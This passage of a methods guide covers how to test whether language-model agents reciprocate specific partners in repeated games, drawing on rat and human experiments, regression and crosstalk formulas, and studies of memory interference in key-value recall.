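The evidence that the last experience had no effect is weaker. Going from CCCD to DDDC changes the last move from defection to cooperation, but it also changes the majority from cooperation to defection. If a rat gives more food both after a cooperative last encounter and after a mostly cooperative week, the two effects can cancel out.

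We can separate them with a little algebra. Let x be the extra help a rat gives if its current partner cooperated, y the extra help if the last partner cooperated, and z the extra help if most partners did. Suppose these influences add up. For each comparison, the table gives how much more help a cooperator gets than a defector, first as a formula and then for two hypothetical rats. The rat in the third column responds only to its current partner, while the rat in the fourth also responds to the last move and the majority.

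| Comparison | Difference in help | x = 1, y = z = 0 | x = 1, y = z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCD and DDDC, one of the first three partners | x − y + z | 1 | 1 |
| DDDC and CCCD, fourth partner | x + y − z | 1 | 1 |
| CDDD and DCCC, first partner | x − y − z | 1 | 0.4 |

The rat experiment included only the comparisons in the first two rows. Their average is x, which measures how strongly a rat responds to its partner. But the comparisons depend on y and z only through the difference between y and z, so they can't distinguish the two hypothetical rats.

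The third row separates them. In CDDD, the first partner cooperated and everyone since has defected, so the first partner's move differs from both the last move and the majority. A rat that still gives this partner more than it gives the first partner in DCCC is responding more strongly to the partner's own move than to the last move and the majority combined. The experimenter can also calculate y by subtracting the third row from the second and halving the result, and z by subtracting the third row from the first and halving the result. Ana's original sequence, CDD, is a shorter version of the same test.

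The estimate for last experience was also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% less food after one sequence to about 7% more, so a moderate effect is possible even without any cancelling. Kettler and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of the partner's role across the days of the encounters (p = 0.14). But they tested for a steady trend over the four days, whereas the competing rules predict a jump between the third partner and the fourth. With six rats per day, the test could also have missed a sizeable change.

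Another weakness is that the researchers assigned roles according to how readily the rats pulled in training. The cooperators may therefore have differed from the defectors in other ways, perhaps by begging more eagerly on the test day, and a focal rat could have responded to that without remembering anything. Engelhardt and Taborsky (2022), in *Food-exchanging Norway rats apply the direct reciprocity decision rule*, avoided this problem. All 21 rats served as both focal rats and partners, and the roles did not depend on temperament. Focal rats still pulled more for partners that had helped them, but the gap was much smaller (7.3 pulls against 6.0). The two experiments also differed in other ways, so temperament may not fully explain why the gap was smaller.

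A blocked platform also differs from a refusal, because the partner may have been willing to help. Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024) acknowledge this in *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, where a lock prevented the unhelpful partners from helping. And a rat that ate beside one partner and went without beside another might simply have come to like the first one's company. Gfrerer and Taborsky guarded against this in one of their dog experiments by giving the focal dog seven pieces of food after an unhelpful partner had left.

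An experimenter working with language models can avoid most of these problems. Coin tosses decide the partners' moves, so Ana's helpfulness isn't linked to any temperament. The record can state that Ben chose not to help or, for comparison, that he was unable to. The experimenter can also use more than two sequences, and even all of them, since four partners with one move each allow only 16.

### Names, numbers and places in a list

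An agent can reciprocate a particular partner only if it can tell which past moves were that partner's. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* (Schweinfurth, 2020) reports that rats can recognise individuals by their distinct odours. A language-model agent has only the text, where it can identify a partner by name, number or position in the list.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models find the item that goes with a name. They gave nine models lists of pairs, such as people and the foods they love, and asked about one pair. They copied part of a model's internal activity while it read one version of the list into its activity while it read another, choosing the versions so that each possible way of finding the answer would give a different result. The models used the pair's position in the list, the name itself and a kind of direct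 pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answers at the beginning and end, but in one model they examined closely, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the positional signal blurred and often led to a neighbouring group.

An agent that partly relies on position could confuse Ben with whoever comes before or after him, especially in a long record. If the partners always act in the same order, it could also respond correctly to Ana by reading the first line of each cycle, without using her name. Randomizing the order prevents this. The results in *Mixing Mechanisms* don't show how often an agent would confuse its partners, because the lists in that paper never repeated an item, while a game record repeats the same two moves throughout.

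Numbers make poor labels for partners because a record is already full of them. For example, "Player 3" may give 3 points in round 3. Numbers also suggest an order. Names avoid these problems but can bring associations, and the names of AI models are especially risky. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models contributed different amounts to a shared pot depending on whether they were told they were playing with another AI agent or with themselves.

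Even meaningless labels can affect how agents behave. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) placed 9 to 25 agents from several model families in games where the group had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. They scored how closely the resulting groups matched the agents' labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). With no labels, the scores were 0.08 or lower. When the researchers shuffled the family names so that they no longer matched the real models, the agents still grouped by the names they saw, with scores of 0.55 to 0.69 in the removal game. The grouping persisted when colours replaced the family names.

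These games did not test reciprocity, but an agent in a reciprocity experiment could have similar preferences. It might treat Ana better because it shares a label with her or because it favours her name. The experimenter should therefore rotate the names among the partners, so that each name belongs to the helpful partner equally often.

Swapping partners' names in the record is a clean test of whether the agent uses them. Suppose the record shows Ana cooperating, Ben defecting and Cleo defecting, and the agent must decide how to treat Ana. The experimenter then swaps the names Ana and Ben, so that the record shows Ben cooperating, Ana defecting and Cleo defecting, and the agent again decides how to treat Ana. The order of the moves is unchanged, so an agent that goes by the first move, the latest move or the majority makes the same choice as before. A direct reciprocator switches from cooperating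 with Ana to defecting.

If the experimenter also changes the decision to be about Ben, the agent faces the original situation under different names. A direct reciprocator should cooperate again. If the agent's choices consistently change, it favours one of the names.

An unlabelled control removes the names from the record. The agent reads that one player helped it and two refused, and that it now faces one of the three. *SODE* (2026) describes a similar setup: agents saw only anonymous counts of cooperation and defection from earlier matches and couldn't connect their current partner with any of them. Direct reciprocity across matches is impossible under these conditions.

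The experimenter still knows which player is which, and can compare the agent's choices after the test partner helped and after it refused. In a balanced schedule, the difference should be zero on trials where another player acted last. If it isn't, the schedule contains some other clue, such as the test partner acting first too often. The same control can show how the agent responds to anonymous help, so it is also useful for measuring generalized reciprocity.

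### Finding the right partner and copying it

An agent could pass all these tests by looking up its current partner's last move and repeating it. It would help Ana after she helped, refuse Ben after he refused, and change its choices correctly when the experimenter swapped their names. The main limit of the design is that the tests can show whom the agent responds to but not why.

For many purposes, it's enough to know whom the agent responds to. The lookup rule is tit-for-tat applied to each partner separately, and Engelhardt and Taborsky point out that tit-for-tat in principle involves both copying and reciprocity. Unlike copying whoever moved last, the lookup rule gives Ana an incentive to help, and she may not care why the agent repays her.

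Experimenters can still narrow down the reason by testing whether the agent is repeating an action or returning a benefit. Engelhardt and Taborsky did this with ten focal rats that each met three kinds of partner. One pulled food for the focal rat. Another pulled food for itself, and the researchers stopped it once it had pulled as often as the helpful partner. The third could pull food for itself for a full seven minutes. The first two kinds of partner each pulled about 5 times on average, and the third pulled about 67 times.

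Half an hour later, focal rats pulled 9.3 times for helpful partners, 6.6 times for limited self-feeders and 5.6 times for unlimited ones. If they had been copying pulling, they would have pulled most for the unlimited self-feeders. The rats responded to the help they had received, although they also gave a fair amount to partners that had given them nothing. In *Reciprocal trading of different commodities in Norway rats*, rats exchanged food for grooming, which is also hard to explain as copying because the repayment required a different action.

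Both methods have simple equivalents for language-model agents. The record can separate the action from the benefit by including rounds in which Ana makes the same move but receives the points herself. An agent that repeats her moves will still cooperate with her afterwards, while one that repays benefits has no benefit from her to repay.

The experimenter can give the agent's options different names from the partners', so that the agent can't repay help by repeating a partner's word. Ana might "send" or "keep", while the agent chooses between "blue" and "green", and the colour that means help changes from trial to trial. To return Ana's help, the agent has to work out what her move did and which colour would do the same for her.

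## Estimating whose past moves drive a decision

When an agent follows a mixture of rules, a regression can estimate how much each rule contributes. It also works for a running game, in which the agent's own earlier moves build up in the record.

### Four past moves and their coefficients

Suppose that in each round the experimenter draws one of three scripted partners at random, and the agent and that partner both move. The experimenter looks up four past moves for each of the agent's decisions, codes them as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and fits this equation:

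log-odds of cooperating = a + b₁ × (this partner's last move) + b₂ × (latest move by anyone else) + b₃ × (agent's last move toward this partner) + b₄ × (agent's latest move toward anyone)

The odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Using log-odds keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds when its move switches from defection to cooperation and the other three stay the same. For example, if an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after its partner cooperates and 0.1 after its partner defects, its odds are 9 and 1/9. These differ by a factor of 81, so b₁ is ln 81, or about 4.4.

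| Coefficient | Past move | What a positive value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | This partner's last move | Direct reciprocity |
| b₂ | Latest move by anyone else | Recent-move copying, generalized reciprocity or confusion between partners |
| b₃ | Agent's last move toward this partner | Persistence with one partner |
| b₄ | Agent's latest move toward anyone | Persistence across partners |

An agent that always cooperates has a large constant a and no response to any of the four moves. If an agent decided early to be kind to Ana and kept to that decision, b₃ is positive. If it cooperates with Ben because it has just cooperated with Ana, b₄ is positive. When the agent's latest decision was about its current partner, b₃ and b₄ multiply the same move, so only their sum matters in those rounds. With three partners drawn at random, this happens in about a third of rounds, and the remaining rounds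 can be used to estimate b₃ and b₄ separately.

The method works poorly for very consistent agents. If an agent always follows tit-for-tat, a larger b₁ always fits slightly better, so no finite value is best. The software then returns a very large coefficient with a very large standard error. The experimenter can add a penalty for large coefficients or compare cooperation rates instead.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses rates of this kind. It groups decisions by the agent's own previous action and its neighbours' level of cooperation, then calculates the share of cooperative choices in each group. This separates persistence from responses to others without assuming anything about log-odds. But because it combines the neighbours into one level, it can't show which neighbour an agent was responding to. Grouping by all four past moves would require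 16 groups, each with enough decisions to give a reliable rate.

### Why the partners' moves have to be random

If partners respond to the agent, their moves carry information about the agent's past moves. Suppose an agent ignores its partner and repeats its last move 95% of the time, while the partner plays tit-for-tat. The partner's last move then copies the agent's move from two rounds ago. The agent cooperates 90.5% of the time after the partner cooperates and 9.5% of the time after the partner defects, because the agent's move is usually the same as it was two rounds earlier.

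*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* classifies a model as a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates and less than 10% of the time after the opponent defects. The agent that ignores its partner would meet both conditions. Both rates account for the opponent's last move but not the model's own.

Including the agent's own last move in the regression solves this problem, but not a closely related one. Suppose the agent cooperates at random, without responding to any earlier move, 90% of the time in half the games and 10% of the time in the other half, perhaps because the prompts differ. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the partner's last move helps to reveal which half a game belongs to. Among rounds in which the agent has just cooperated, it cooperates again 89% of the time if the partner's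 last move was cooperation and 50% of the time if it was defection. The regression would show strong reciprocity, even after allowing for the agent's own last move.

Randomizing the partner's moves removes both problems, because a random move can't reveal anything about the agent. Of the five opponents in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, only the one that cooperates at random with probability 0.5 is suitable. Two others always cooperate or always defect, so their moves never vary within a game. The last two respond to the model's own moves. Tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move, and the other cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects.

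Randomizing the partners protects b₁ and b₂ from confounding, but not b₃ and b₄, because the agent still chooses its own moves. In the example with two kinds of game, the agent's last move predicts its next one even though the agent never deliberately repeats itself. To estimate true persistence, the experimenter has to put moves chosen by coin toss in the record as the agent's own, as in the lag design.

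### Repaying the partner or repeating oneself

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, measured persistence in five commercial models. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, for 10,000 games in all. The main purpose was to test whether multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes behaviour. Under standard theory, it should not, but Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the scale.

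Their analysis uses the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy. In p_CD, the agent cooperated and its partner defected in the previous round, and the other three follow the same pattern. With the scaling that matches their definitions, the contrasts are:

reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD) / 2

persistence = (p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD) / 2

Reciprocity is the agent's cooperation rate after its partner cooperated minus its rate after the partner defected, averaged equally over whether the agent itself had cooperated or defected. Persistence is the same difference for the agent's own last move, averaged equally over the partner's. Tit-for-tat scores 1 for reciprocity and 0 for persistence. Matching is the agent's cooperation rate after both players made the same move minus its rate after they made different moves. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only if the players' last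 moves matched, scores 1 for matching.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.095 | 0.749 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 |

All five models depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, though the difference was small for Claude. Qwen cooperated a little less after its partner cooperated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a sixth model that Han and colleagues analysed separately, also had negative reciprocity (−0.171) and high persistence (0.620).

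Some of this persistence probably reflects stable tendencies rather than repetition. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and the estimates combine games with both instructions. Oddly, Qwen cooperated far more when told it was selfish, by about 73 percentage points on average. Given Qwen's overall cooperation rate of 43.5%, agents that chose every move independently, at Qwen's average rate for their instruction, would still have a persistence of about 0.53. The partners weren't scripted, so the reciprocity scores may also be too high or too low. Han and colleagues treat the contrasts as descriptions, not evidence of what causes the choices.

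They also warn against comparing p_CD with p_DC, the rounds in which the two players made different moves, to find out whose move the agent follows. The difference p_CD − p_DC always equals persistence minus reciprocity, so an agent with positive reciprocity can seem to reward defection. Suppose p_CC = 0.9, p_CD = 0.6, p_DC = 0.4 and p_DD = 0.1. In these rounds, the agent cooperates more often after its partner defected (0.6) than after its partner cooperated (0.4), but its persistence is 0.5 and its reciprocity is 0.3. GPT-5.4 Nano would also seem to reward defection on this measure, although its reciprocity is positive.

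### When a response goes to the wrong player

Besides persistence, which concerns the agent's own past moves, the main alternative to direct reciprocity as an explanation is that the agent is responding to a move by someone other than its current partner. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models how such misdirected responses affect cooperation. In the model, each player in a network plays a separate repeated donation game with each neighbour, and at each step a randomly chosen pair plays one round.

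Every player has a reactive strategy (p, q) and keeps a separate note, C (cooperate) or D (defect), for each neighbour. After a round with Ana, the player's note for Ana becomes C with probability p if she cooperated and q if she defected. The next time they meet, the player plays the recorded move. But with probability γ, the crosstalk rate, the player instead uses the note for whichever neighbour it played most recently.

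Crosstalk can carry a defection from one game into another, whereas an ordinary mistake affects only the game in which it happens. If one player always defects and all the others use tit-for-tat, everyone eventually becomes a defector, in any network and at any crosstalk rate above zero. A tit-for-tat player that has just met the defector sometimes punishes an innocent neighbour, who then retaliates and may also punish somebody else.

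Forgiveness stops the spread of defection. Reiter and colleagues simulated 15 forgiving players (p = 1, q = 1/3) and one constant defector, with b = 3 and c = 1. When everybody played everybody else, the forgiving players earned more on average than the defector as long as γ was at most 0.41. On a circle, where each player has two neighbours, they earned more as long as γ was at most 0.85.

Most of this difference comes from how often a player's most recent partner is also its current one. On a circle, this happens half the time, and crosstalk then has no effect, so a γ of 0.85 misdirects about 43% of responses. With 15 possible partners, it rarely happens, so a γ of 0.41 misdirects about 38%. For the same reason, an experimenter who included trials in which the current partner also acted last would underestimate γ.

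Too much forgiveness is also harmful. Reiter and colleagues found that the maximum forgiveness that can still hold off a defector falls as γ rises. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition helps explain why. With p = 1, crosstalk reduces the agent's response to a partner's own conduct from 1 − q to (1 − γ)(1 − q), which must exceed c/b for a selfish partner to benefit from cooperating. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.25, q has to be below 0.56, compared with 0.67 without crosstalk. This ignores any help that reaches the partner indirectly through other players. Without crosstalk, forgiving players have their largest advantage over a defector at q = 0. As γ increases, the best q first rises, because some forgiveness keeps defection from spreading, and then falls, because forgiveness mostly benefits the defector at high crosstalk rates.

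When strategies could evolve, with b = 10 and γ = 0.5, forgiving cooperation emerged on a circle and on a square grid, but not when every player played every other player. The number of partners a player has may therefore matter as much as how often it confuses one partner with another.

### From conflict trials to a crosstalk rate

The same model gives a way to estimate γ from an agent's choices. If the current partner cooperated and somebody else then defected, the agent responds to the partner with probability 1 − γ and to the other player with probability γ. Swapping the two moves gives the opposite case:

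P(C | partner C, other D) = (1 − γ)p + γq

P(C | partner D, other C) = (1 − γ)q + γp

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2γ)(p − q), the difference between the two types of conflict trial. Crosstalk makes no difference in agreement trials, so the agent cooperates with probability p if both players cooperated and q if both defected, a difference of p − q. Dividing the conflict-trial difference by the agreement-trial difference leaves

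1 − 2γ

Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time when both players cooperated and 10% when both defected, so p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. In conflict trials, it cooperates 70% of the time if its partner cooperated and 30% if its partner defected. The ratio of the two differences is (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. This ratio equals 1 − 2γ, so γ = 0.25, which means the agent responds to the wrong player in a quarter of conflict trials.

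A ratio of 1 means that γ is 0 and every response goes to the right partner. A ratio of 0 means that γ is 0.5 and both players' moves matter equally. A ratio of −1 means that γ is 1, as it would be for an agent that always copies the latest move.

The conflict-trial difference alone would be as misleading as the shortcut Han and colleagues warn against. It equals the effect of the partner's move minus the effect of the other player's move, so it is zero both for an agent that responds equally to both players and for one that ignores them. The agreement-trial difference distinguishes these cases because it is the sum of the two effects. If it is close to zero, the agent barely responds to anyone, and γ has no useful meaning.

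The logistic regression describes the same behaviour in log-odds. For this agent, b₁ is about 3.0 and b₂ about 1.4. Because log-odds are not probabilities, b₂'s share of their total is 0.31, while the correct γ is 0.25. A linear regression gives the right share because it predicts the probability directly. Its coefficients would be 0.6 for the partner's move and 0.2 for the other player's, and 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25.

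The estimate also depends on whose move replaces the partner's. Reiter and colleagues consider a version where the player uses its note for a random neighbour instead of the most recent one. Cooperation settles at the same level in the long run. But in an experiment with three partners, some misdirected responses would then be based on the move of the other partner who acted less recently. Suppose crosstalk occurs on 30% of decisions and picks each of the three partners equally often. It misdirects 20% of responses, but the ratio would give a γ of only 0.11. Adding a separate term for each other partner's last move would capture the remaining misdirected responses.

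In another version, players combine their current partner's last move with an average of everyone's last moves and compare the result with a threshold. Higher values of γ again made cooperation less stable, but the formulas for conflict trials don't apply to these players because a small change in the average can reverse a decision.

### Students with two games at once

Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, tested 316 students at the University of Exeter in repeated donation games. A player could give up 2 points to give the co-player 4 in the high-benefit game or 3 in the low-benefit game. One group played only one of the games, a second played both with the same co-player, and a third played both with a different co-player in each. Everyone played at least 20 rounds, and after that each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another.

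| Treatment | Cooperation, high-benefit game | Cooperation, low-benefit game |
|---|---|---|
| One game only | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Both games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Both games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Playing two games reduced cooperation, whether with one partner or two, although the drop with the same partner was only marginally significant in the low-benefit game (p = 0.056). Simulations by Rossetti and colleagues had predicted more cooperation with the same partner, because a player can punish a defection in one game by defecting in both. Much of the drop can't be due to misdirected responses, because cooperation was already lower in the first round, when there were no past moves to respond to.

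Rossetti and colleagues say that a player treats the games as *independent* if the choice in each game depends only on what the co-player did in that game. Otherwise the player shows *linkage*. They measured it with linear regressions of each choice on the co-players' last moves in the two games:

| | Same partner, high | Same partner, low | Different partners, high | Different partners, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
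| Co-player's last move in the high-benefit game | 0.450 | 0.157 | 0.637 | 0.023 |
| Co-player's last move in the low-benefit game | 0.189 | 0.264 | 0.095 | 0.513 |
| Extra effect if both moves were cooperative | 0.068 | 0.275 | −0.079 | 0.070 |
| Constant | 0.198 | 0.181 | 0.205 | 0.210 |

Linkage was strong when students played both games with the same partner. The estimated probability that a student cooperated in the high-benefit game was 90.5% if the partner had cooperated in both games, but 64.8% if the partner had cooperated only in the high-benefit game. When students played the two games with different partners, the corresponding probabilities were 85.8% and 84.2%. The only statistically significant sign of linkage between different partners was the effect of the move by the partner in the low-benefit game on students' choices in the high-benefit game (0.095, p = 0.024).

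Adding up the coefficients gives the four probabilities that the crosstalk formula requires. For the high-benefit game with different partners, they are:

| | Other co-player cooperated | Other co-player defected |
|---|---|---|
| **High-benefit partner cooperated** | 0.858 | 0.842 |
| **High-benefit partner defected** | 0.300 | 0.205 |

The conflict difference is 0.842 − 0.300 = 0.542, and the agreement difference is 0.858 − 0.205 = 0.653. Their ratio is 0.83, so γ is about 0.09. The same calculation for the low-benefit game gives about 0.10.

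These values only illustrate the arithmetic, and Rossetti and colleagues did not calculate them. The two games ran simultaneously, so neither co-player's move was the latest. The payoffs also differed, whereas the formula assumes the same p and q for everyone. The co-players were other students, not scripted partners, so a habitually generous student will tend to have cooperative partners in both games. This could make the games look linked even if the student responded to neither partner. A term for the student's own past moves might reduce this bias, but the regressions do not include one.

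The formula also implies that the other co-player's move matters equally whether the partner cooperated or defected. In the high-benefit game, the estimated effects were 0.016 and 0.095. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the data neither confirm nor clearly contradict this prediction.

### How many trials are enough

Estimating γ takes more trials than one might expect. Suppose an experimenter has 50 conflict trials in which the partner cooperated and 50 in which the partner defected, with cooperation rates of 0.7 and 0.3. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

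√(0.7 × 0.3/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.092

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that, or ±0.18. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.58.

Dividing by the agreement-trial difference adds uncertainty. With another 50 trials in each agreement cell, γ in the worked example is 0.25 ± 0.12. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 would require about 280 trials in each of the four cells. With 50 trials per cell, a γ as low as the students' 0.09 would be indistinguishable from zero.

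The margins are wider if the experimenter takes several decisions from one record, because these decisions tend to resemble each other. For example, a record that makes the agent suspicious early on may lower its cooperation in every later round. If n decisions come from each record and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent trials. With ten decisions per record and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8. If each cell's 50 trials came from five such records of its own, they would give about as much precision as 18 independent trials, and the margin would widen from ±0.18 to ±0.30.

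Both experiments accounted for this. To calculate margins of error, Han and colleagues repeatedly drew whole games at random from their data, keeping all ten rounds and both agents together. Rossetti and colleagues compared average cooperation rates between groups of interacting players. They counted each group of four students in the different-partners treatment as one unit, because everyone in it could influence everyone else. Their 316 students therefore provided only 97 units for comparing the treatments.

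Taking one decision from each record avoids correlation within records, but only if the records differ. Sending a model the same record 50 times gives a precise estimate of its response to that record. That response might depend on the order of moves or on Ana's name, so 50 different records with one decision each are more informative.

### Confusion or deliberate generosity

A precise estimate of γ doesn't explain why responses go to the wrong player. One agent might mix up its partners on a quarter of its decisions and treat Ana as if she had done what Ben did. Another might always track who did what correctly but, on a quarter of its decisions, choose to pass on the treatment it last received. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 for both agents, each cooperates 70% of the time in one type of conflict trial and 30% in the other, and γ is 0.25 for both. An agent that copies the latest move in the text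 on a quarter of its decisions would produce the same rates and the same γ.

Reiter and colleagues note that crosstalk in their model can represent either limited working memory or what they call upstream reciprocity, a form of generalized reciprocity in which an agent responds to its last experience. The dynamics of cooperation are the same in both cases. This helps when predicting whether cooperation will survive in a group, but it is a serious limitation when trying to find out how an agent makes its choices.

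In the same-partner treatment, γ can't measure confusion between people, because each student had only one co-player. Yet applying the formula to that treatment's high-benefit game gives a γ of about 0.32, far higher than with different partners. Many students may have decided that a partner who defected in one game deserved less help in the other. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the linkage in either treatment, because Rossetti and colleagues reminded students of their co-players' previous decisions before each new choice.

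Asking an agent for decisions about both partners at once can help show whether it confuses them. In Rossetti and colleagues' model of imperfect recall, a confused player swaps the two co-players' moves, which matters only if the moves differed. If Ana cooperated and Ben defected, a tit-for-tat player that swaps them will defect against Ana and cooperate with Ben in the same round. An agent that passes on its latest experience would treat both alike, so frequent crossed errors of this kind would suggest confusion. Their absence would not rule confusion out, since an agent that has lost track of only one partner may also treat both alike. Recall probes, which ask the agent directly what each partner did, test its memory separately from its choices.

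## Telling a memory failure from a failure to reciprocate

An agent that punishes Ana for Ben's defection may have confused the two or may be deliberately treating Ana as Ben treated it, and its choices alone can't show which. A better record of its suppliers would help a forgetful purchasing agent, but even a perfect record wouldn't change how an indifferent one treats them.

### Partners as keys, moves as values

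An interleaved record has the same form as key-value updating, a memory task that researchers already give to language models. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "tools: plunger", in which each key keeps receiving new values, and then has to report each key's latest value. In a game record, the partners are the keys and their moves are the values. If Ana cooperates and later defects, her value changes from C to D, and an agent playing tit-for-tat with her needs to retrieve the D.

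Other entries can interfere with recall of a partner's move. In *proactive interference*, older information about an item disrupts recall of its latest value, as when Ana's earlier cooperation makes it harder to recall her recent defection. In *retroactive interference*, newer information disrupts recall of something earlier, as when Ben's and Cleo's later moves make Ana's harder to recall.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) measured proactive interference by giving models a stream in which 46 keys received between 3 and 400 values each, in random order. The prompt named the keys before and after the stream and asked for the latest value of each. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included commercial ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each doubling of the number of values per key lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage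 points. Medium-sized and large models were perfect with 3 values per key. With 400, all but one of the medium-sized models got nothing right, while the large ones stayed relatively accurate.

Most of the wrong answers were outdated values of the right key. When the stream was short, models that erred tended to give the second most recent value. As old values accumulated, they gave much earlier ones, and eventually values that had never appeared.

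A stream with more old values is also longer, so Wang and Sun also tested streams of a fixed length. All 46 keys still received 125 or 350 values, but the prompt asked about only some of them. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to track two keys but right less than 5% of the time when it had to track all 46, so length alone can't explain the failures. But this comparison varies how many answers the model has to give while the number of old values competing with each answer stays the same. The better evidence for interference is that the models kept giving old values.

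Telling models to forget a key's earlier values improved accuracy by only less than 10 percentage points when each key had 100 values, and the errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes changing the architecture so that outdated entries receive less attention, but tests this only on a model with 793,000 parameters.

### Remembering the first move better than the latest

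In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models on two kinds of interference, using the same streams for both. Asking for each key's latest value tested proactive interference, and asking for its first value tested retroactive interference from everything that came later. With 3 values per key, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and only 3% of the latest ones.

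All 39 models scored worse overall on the latest values than on earlier ones. The average gap was 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps (d = 1.73), which is very large. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, because new associations disrupt old ones more than the reverse. An agent with the models' weakness might keep treating Ana according to her early conduct, which an experimenter could mistake for loyalty or a grudge.

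More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so an experimenter can't count on an agent to say when it has lost track.

The newest models in this comparison date from 2025, and they differ widely. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost no gap, scoring 170 for the latest values and 178 for the first ones. GPT-5 scored 99 and 186, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 scored 22 and 186. Later models may do better, but these differences are too large for an experimenter to assume that a given model has a good memory.

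It is also unclear whether larger models resist proactive interference better. Wang and Sun found that they do, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship. The null result is weak evidence because Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of commercial models and assigned 2.5 trillion parameters each to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

These tasks are a limited guide to most games, where interference is likely to be much weaker. A task with 46 keys and 300 values per key has 13,800 pairs, whereas a game with five partners and 30 rounds has 30 moves by partners. Each decision in a game also requires recalling only one partner's latest move, rather than giving 46 answers.

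The other feature could make the tasks too easy. Each value belonged to its key's category, so a model that confused "tools" with "visual art" would have had to name a hammer as an art form. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, the model gave a value from the wrong key in 0.7% of the errors on latest values, and a value from the right key in 56.1%. In most of the rest, it gave no value. Partners in a game all share the same two moves, so a C could belong to Ana or to any other partner, and models could confuse partners far more often than they confused these keys.

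### Ana's older move instead of Ben's newer one

The key-value results suggest an error that the earlier designs can miss. An agent deciding how to treat Ana might respond to one of her older moves instead of her latest. Unlike a copier, this agent has the right partner but outdated information.

Suppose all partners' moves are coin tosses and a tit-for-tat agent responds to Ana's second-to-last move on 20% of its decisions. Her older move matches her latest one half the time, so the agent cooperates 90% of the time if she last cooperated and 10% of the time if she last defected, whatever Ben did. The difference between these rates is 0.8 in both conflict and agreement trials, which gives a crosstalk rate of zero. An agent with a perfect memory that plays p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 would produce the same results.

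Adding Ana's second-to-last move to the regression reveals the problem. In a linear regression, her latest move would have a coefficient of 0.8 and the one before it 0.2. This check requires records in which partners have moved more than once, because otherwise the agent has no older move to use.

The experimenter should also vary the number of earlier moves per partner, perhaps from none to twenty. The agent's error rate should rise with that number if old moves interfere, and stay the same if the agent is merely a little random. To control for the record's length, the experimenter can hold the total number of moves and the position of Ana's latest move constant, changing only how many of the earlier moves are hers.

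An agent that deliberately keeps a tally will also respond to Ana's older moves, but it may still be able to report her last move correctly, which an agent with memory interference often can't.

These errors can affect a whole population. A Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release, *Cooperation*, describes simulated agents that sometimes forgot what a partner did in the previous round and based their decision on earlier rounds. Forgetting reduced the spread of cooperation, but less so when agents interacted mostly with a few partners. The underlying study, Stevens (2018), found that the type of memory error also influenced how much the agents cooperated.

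### How well people remember their partners

People make many errors even when remembering is their only task. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) showed 216 people in Berlin the photographs, names and moves of 5, 10 or 15 simulated partners. Participants met every partner once per round, in random order, and had to recall his previous move before seeing the new one. They earned money for each correct answer. The moves were random, so knowing a partner's general character did not help.

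| Number of partners | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 22.5% |
| 15 | 24.0% |

With only two possible answers, someone who remembers nothing will still be right half the time. We would therefore expect a 24% error rate from people who guess on 48% of trials.

The number of earlier moves per partner, which was also 5, 10 or 15, made no difference. People therefore had trouble with intervening partners but not with a partner's own outdated moves, at least over this range. The key-value studies found that outdated values badly impair language models, although those studies used far more outdated values than the human experiment did. An experimenter who copied the design of the human experiment and varied only the number of partners could miss the models' main weakness.

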